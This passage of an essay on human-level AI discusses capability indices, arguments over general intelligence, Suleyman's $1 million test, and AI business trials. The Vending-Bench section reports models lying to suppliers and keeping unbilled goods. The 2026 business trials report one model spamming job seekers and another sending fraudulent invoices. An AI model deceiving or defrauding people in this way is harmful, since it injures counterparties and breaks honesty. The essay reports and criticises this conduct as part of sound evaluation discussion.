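The models rank in the same order on both tests, so a single index would rank them easily. But the adult does worse than every model on science and better than every model on puzzles, so the adult's rank depends on how the tests are weighted. The adult comes between B and C if the tests count equally, and drops to between A and B if science counts for three-quarters of the total. There is no way to tell from the models' scores which weighting is right.

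Real scores have the same problem. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, reports that most people score almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. To fit people and models on one scale, the researchers had to drop eight benchmarks that people find easy.

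They then estimated four abilities separately. In late August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, they judged that the best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and were just reaching the level of skilled generalists on long practical tasks. On abstract puzzles, the models had probably passed average adults but not experts. These estimates are rough because the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

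Hendrycks and colleagues also score abilities separately. Each of their ten abilities is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult on all of them. In 2025 they gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. The separate scores largely meet Mitchell's objection, because readers can see where a model is strong or weak. The total is less useful, since a system that could never remember anything new might still score 90%. The weights make no difference at 100%, so that is a clear target, but how far a system falls short of it depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

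### Judging generality without a scale

In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But they argue that we can still recognise clear cases: humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

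Chen and colleagues look for breadth across many fields and good performance in each. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires expert work such as solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the lower two, and that it would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of an individual person.

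This argument is a strong reply to anyone who concludes that no machine can have general intelligence because there is no single scale for it. A doctor can call a patient healthy without measuring a single quantity called health. But the argument doesn't define a human level, because recognising clear cases doesn't tell us how to rank a model that beats experts at science and loses to children at puzzles. It also doesn't answer LeCun's view that even humans lack general intelligence, which Chen and colleagues set aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI.

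They also criticise sceptics whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success". The same criticism could be made of Mitchell's history. When a machine learns to hold a conversation, one can conclude either that conversation never required general intelligence or that the machine has some. The history cannot show which is right without an independent account of general intelligence, which Mitchell asks scientists to develop.

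Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it human-centred bias to expect bodily skills. Tim Maudlin argued that how a system produces its answers matters, since a large enough look-up table could give the right answers with no intelligence. Mitchell's group asked models to explain their rules for a similar reason.

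Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends AGI as a goal on grounds similar to Toner's. He argues that a distant goal can be clear even if its edges blur as we approach. A walker can head for a forest without deciding which tree comes first. The comparison works less well if abilities are jagged, because a system may then progress towards one part of the goal without getting closer to another.

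The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, support Mitchell's view that intelligence has no single scale. They argue that combining many abilities into one score requires choosing weights, and that another equally plausible choice would give a very different result. In support, they cite Howard Gardner's claim that people's abilities are largely separate, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence for *g*. The argument about weights doesn't depend on Gardner's claim, since the models in the invented table had perfectly correlated scores.

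Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further than Mitchell does in her 2024 essay, because they want to abandon the progression from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. Yet they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, which is close to the view Mitchell attributes to AI researchers. So it is possible to define intelligence in terms of goals and still reject the idea that it falls on a single scale.

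They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They do not think such mistakes prove that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than being fooled by optical illusions proves that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a model has a broad range of human abilities.

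## Mustafa Suleyman: test what an AI can do in the world

In 2023, while running the start-up Inflection AI, Suleyman argued that we should ask what an AI can get done. His objection doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. He made the argument in an article that July and in *The Coming Wave*, his book about AI and biotechnology.

### A stage between today's AI and AGI

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if people couldn't tell it from a human in a typed conversation. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, wrote that language models had arguably passed this test, but that passing it revealed little about what they could achieve or how they would affect society. A model might write a convincing business plan but be unable to carry out any of it. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence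 is outdated*, he also told Bloomberg that Turing's test doesn't show whether a system can plan ahead.

Suleyman objects that AGI distracts people. He thought the public debate covered only the AI already in phones and chatbots, and a speculative AGI or superintelligence that might threaten humanity at some unknown date. He expected something in between, which he called artificial capable intelligence (ACI), to transform the economy much sooner. He called overlooking this stage "as myopic as it is dangerous". An ACI could achieve complex goals in the real world with little oversight. Inside a company, it could plan, hire, manufacture and sell while a few human managers checked its work. The same abilities could help someone win an election or take over an enemy's computer systems.

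He therefore rejects human-level AI as a guide to the near future, though he doesn't call the idea incoherent. His argument depends on ACI arriving before AGI, which he expects to come later, if it comes at all. If the two arrived together, there would be no earlier stage for people to overlook while debating AGI.

### The modern Turing test

Suleyman's test of ACI is whether an AI can carry out the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts, and create and run marketing campaigns. People would still approve some decisions, open a bank account and sign documents.

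OpenAI's definition of AGI also refers to economic value, but it compares machines with human workers. Suleyman's test sets a sum of money instead, so nobody has to decide which humans to compare the AI with.

Suleyman also doesn't say how many approvals are too many, and a person who approved every product and price would largely be running the business. The instruction to "make $1 million" could mean $1 million in sales or in profit. A shop that buys goods for $950,000 and sells them for $1 million has made a profit of only $50,000. Fortune took Suleyman to mean that the original $100,000 must grow to $1 million, which is a profit of $900,000.

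In July 2023 Suleyman wrote that something like this "could be as little as two years away". Fortune reported this as a prediction that AI would pass the test within two years, but Suleyman had been more careful. He noted that AI still needed a reliable memory and better ways to divide a large goal into smaller ones. He also wanted a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone used such a system in the real world. Two years was too optimistic even as a best case. In June 2025, a month before the two years ended, Anthropic reported that its model had lost money running a small office shop.

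Suleyman restated the test in January 2026. According to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026), he called ACI the next big milestone on the way to AGI and asked whether an agent could take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1 million". The word "legally" rules out fraud, which the 2023 instruction did not mention, but the shorter wording omits the retail platform and the deadline.

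### What a pass would show

The deadline matters because money can grow without any skill. Hackaday (2023), a website for electronics hobbyists, suggested that a simple script for picking mutual funds could pass the test given enough time. At 7% a year, $100,000 takes 34 years to become $1 million. A deadline of "a few months" rules out that script, but the 2026 wording does not.

The 2026 wording doesn't exclude legal gambling either. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake wins one time in ten. If 20 systems each staked everything on a separate such bet, the chance of at least one passing would be 88%.

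Requiring the AI to run a retail business rules out casino gambling, but luck can still affect the result. A product may take off because a celebrity wears it, and a shop that does well before Christmas might fail in January. Suppose a developer runs the test 20 times, staking $100,000 each time. If one run returns $1 million and the other 19 return nothing, the developer can announce a pass despite losing $1 million overall. If every run instead returned $300,000, none would pass, but the developer would make $4 million. The second system is clearly better at business, so a fair report of the test would have to include the number of attempts and the total return.

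There is also no human success rate for comparison, so it is hard to know whether an AI that passed in 5% of its attempts would be a poor entrepreneur or a remarkable one. Hackaday objected that most people would fail, and so would not count as intelligent. Suleyman can answer that he isn't testing intelligence, but the objection is more serious for his use of the test as a warning of job losses. Most employees couldn't turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so an AI could replace a great many workers before it passed the test, and the warning would come too late.

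Even so, repeated passes would be strong evidence of ability. Mitchell worries that models do well in exams because they have seen similar questions, but no model can memorise what customers will buy next month. The test also requires many abilities to work together for months. If a business depended on eight steps and a system had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would get all eight right only 43% of the time. A system with jagged abilities could score well on average and still go bankrupt because it negotiated badly. Earning a million dollars from real customers is also itself an economic effect, which an exam score can only help to predict.

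The test does not measure how quickly a system learns, which is what Goldfeder and colleagues care about. A system that already knew the retail trade could pass without learning much.

### Simulated vending machines

The longest-running trials of this kind are much smaller. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, has each model run a simulated business for a simulated year, starting with $500 and one vending machine. The model finds suppliers online, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

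GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, the highest score in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. Astra multiplied its starting $500 by 31, more than the tenfold increase Suleyman asks for. But multiplying $500 is easier than multiplying the $100,000 in his test, because one vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks. The final balance also leaves out the cost of using the model, which was $810 per run for Astra.

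Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's score. Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2* concludes that even the top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. That conclusion is too firm, because Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 rather than measuring it in human play. The original Vending-Bench had a human baseline of $844, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The newer version has harsher suppliers and a different scoring system, so that figure doesn't show how people would do on it.

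A bank balance also doesn't show how a model made its money. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too, and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Astra made the most money and never lied, so dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score. To enforce the word "legally" in Suleyman's newer wording, someone would have to read the AI's emails as well as its accounts.

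### An office shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment into a real office in 2025. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The model was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that "we would not hire Claudius".

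The second phase went better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes newer models, better tools and new shops in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making the model check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. But Anthropic changed many things at once, so we can't credit all of the improvement to better models.

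The shopkeeper still relied heavily on people, who delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and corrected its mistakes, such as a plan to fix the price of onions months in advance, which US law forbids. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal tried a similar system with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism.

About a year after the project began, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better with Anthropic's machine. His company builds these systems, so his claim needs support from a trial with human shopkeepers. An office shop also has captive customers, whereas Suleyman's test requires an AI to find its own.

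### Real businesses in 2026

In a later experiment, an AI agent started with the same amount of money as in Suleyman's test, but it ran a physical shop, so this was not an attempt at the test itself. Andon Labs gave the agent, called Luna, $100,000 to open the shop in San Francisco, and Luna arranged a lease, bargained with suppliers and hired staff, according to Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026). A visitor in September found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to an SFGate report relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

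Other trials let models choose their own business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Almost every model chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 had sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done, which Bottleneck Labs cancelled at once. If some of the strangers had paid, a test that looked only at revenue would have counted the fraud as success.

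The closest attempt at Suleyman's test began on 30 November 2026. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help allowed. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

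| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. A model that did nothing would have beaten all three. Ranking models by profit rewards caution when every model is losing money, while Suleyman's fixed threshold rewards gambling. Fable showed more commercial ability than Astra despite its larger losses. It sold same-day funeral programmes and permit reports for builders, and turned 1.7% of ad clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

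The models had 77 hours instead of the few months in Suleyman's test, and a hundredth of the capital he specified. New businesses often lose money in their first week, so the results can't show how a model would do on the full test. But none of the businesses made a profit, and Andon Labs concluded that the models cannot yet run a profitable business alone, though they are getting close.

Suleyman expected ACI to come before AGI. If Brockman was right in September 2026 that AGI was already here, it arrived before any AI had publicly passed the test for ACI. Either ACI is not a step on the way to AGI, or Brockman was using an easier definition of AGI than Suleyman's.

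### Suleyman's own human comparisons

At Microsoft, Suleyman has often gone back to comparing AI with people. He calls his goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and serves people. But "superintelligence" usually means ability beyond that of humans, so the name still depends on a comparison with people.

In February 2026 Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. By June he was saying that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months, according to Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*. Okemwa presents this as a reversal. The two statements are compatible if a job involves more than its separate tasks, such as taking responsibility for the result, but the second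 is much less dramatic.

In September, Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reported another comparison of AI with people. Three months later, according to Lichtenberg's *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (2026), Suleyman predicted that models would exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest.

These statements don't contradict his 2023 article, because he never called human-level AI meaningless. But they are harder to check than the test he proposed there. "Human performance" doesn't specify which humans, so people could still be arguing in 2028 about whether the forecast had come true. The modern Turing test is also underspecified, but an agreed deadline, a limit on human help and audited accounts would fix most of that.
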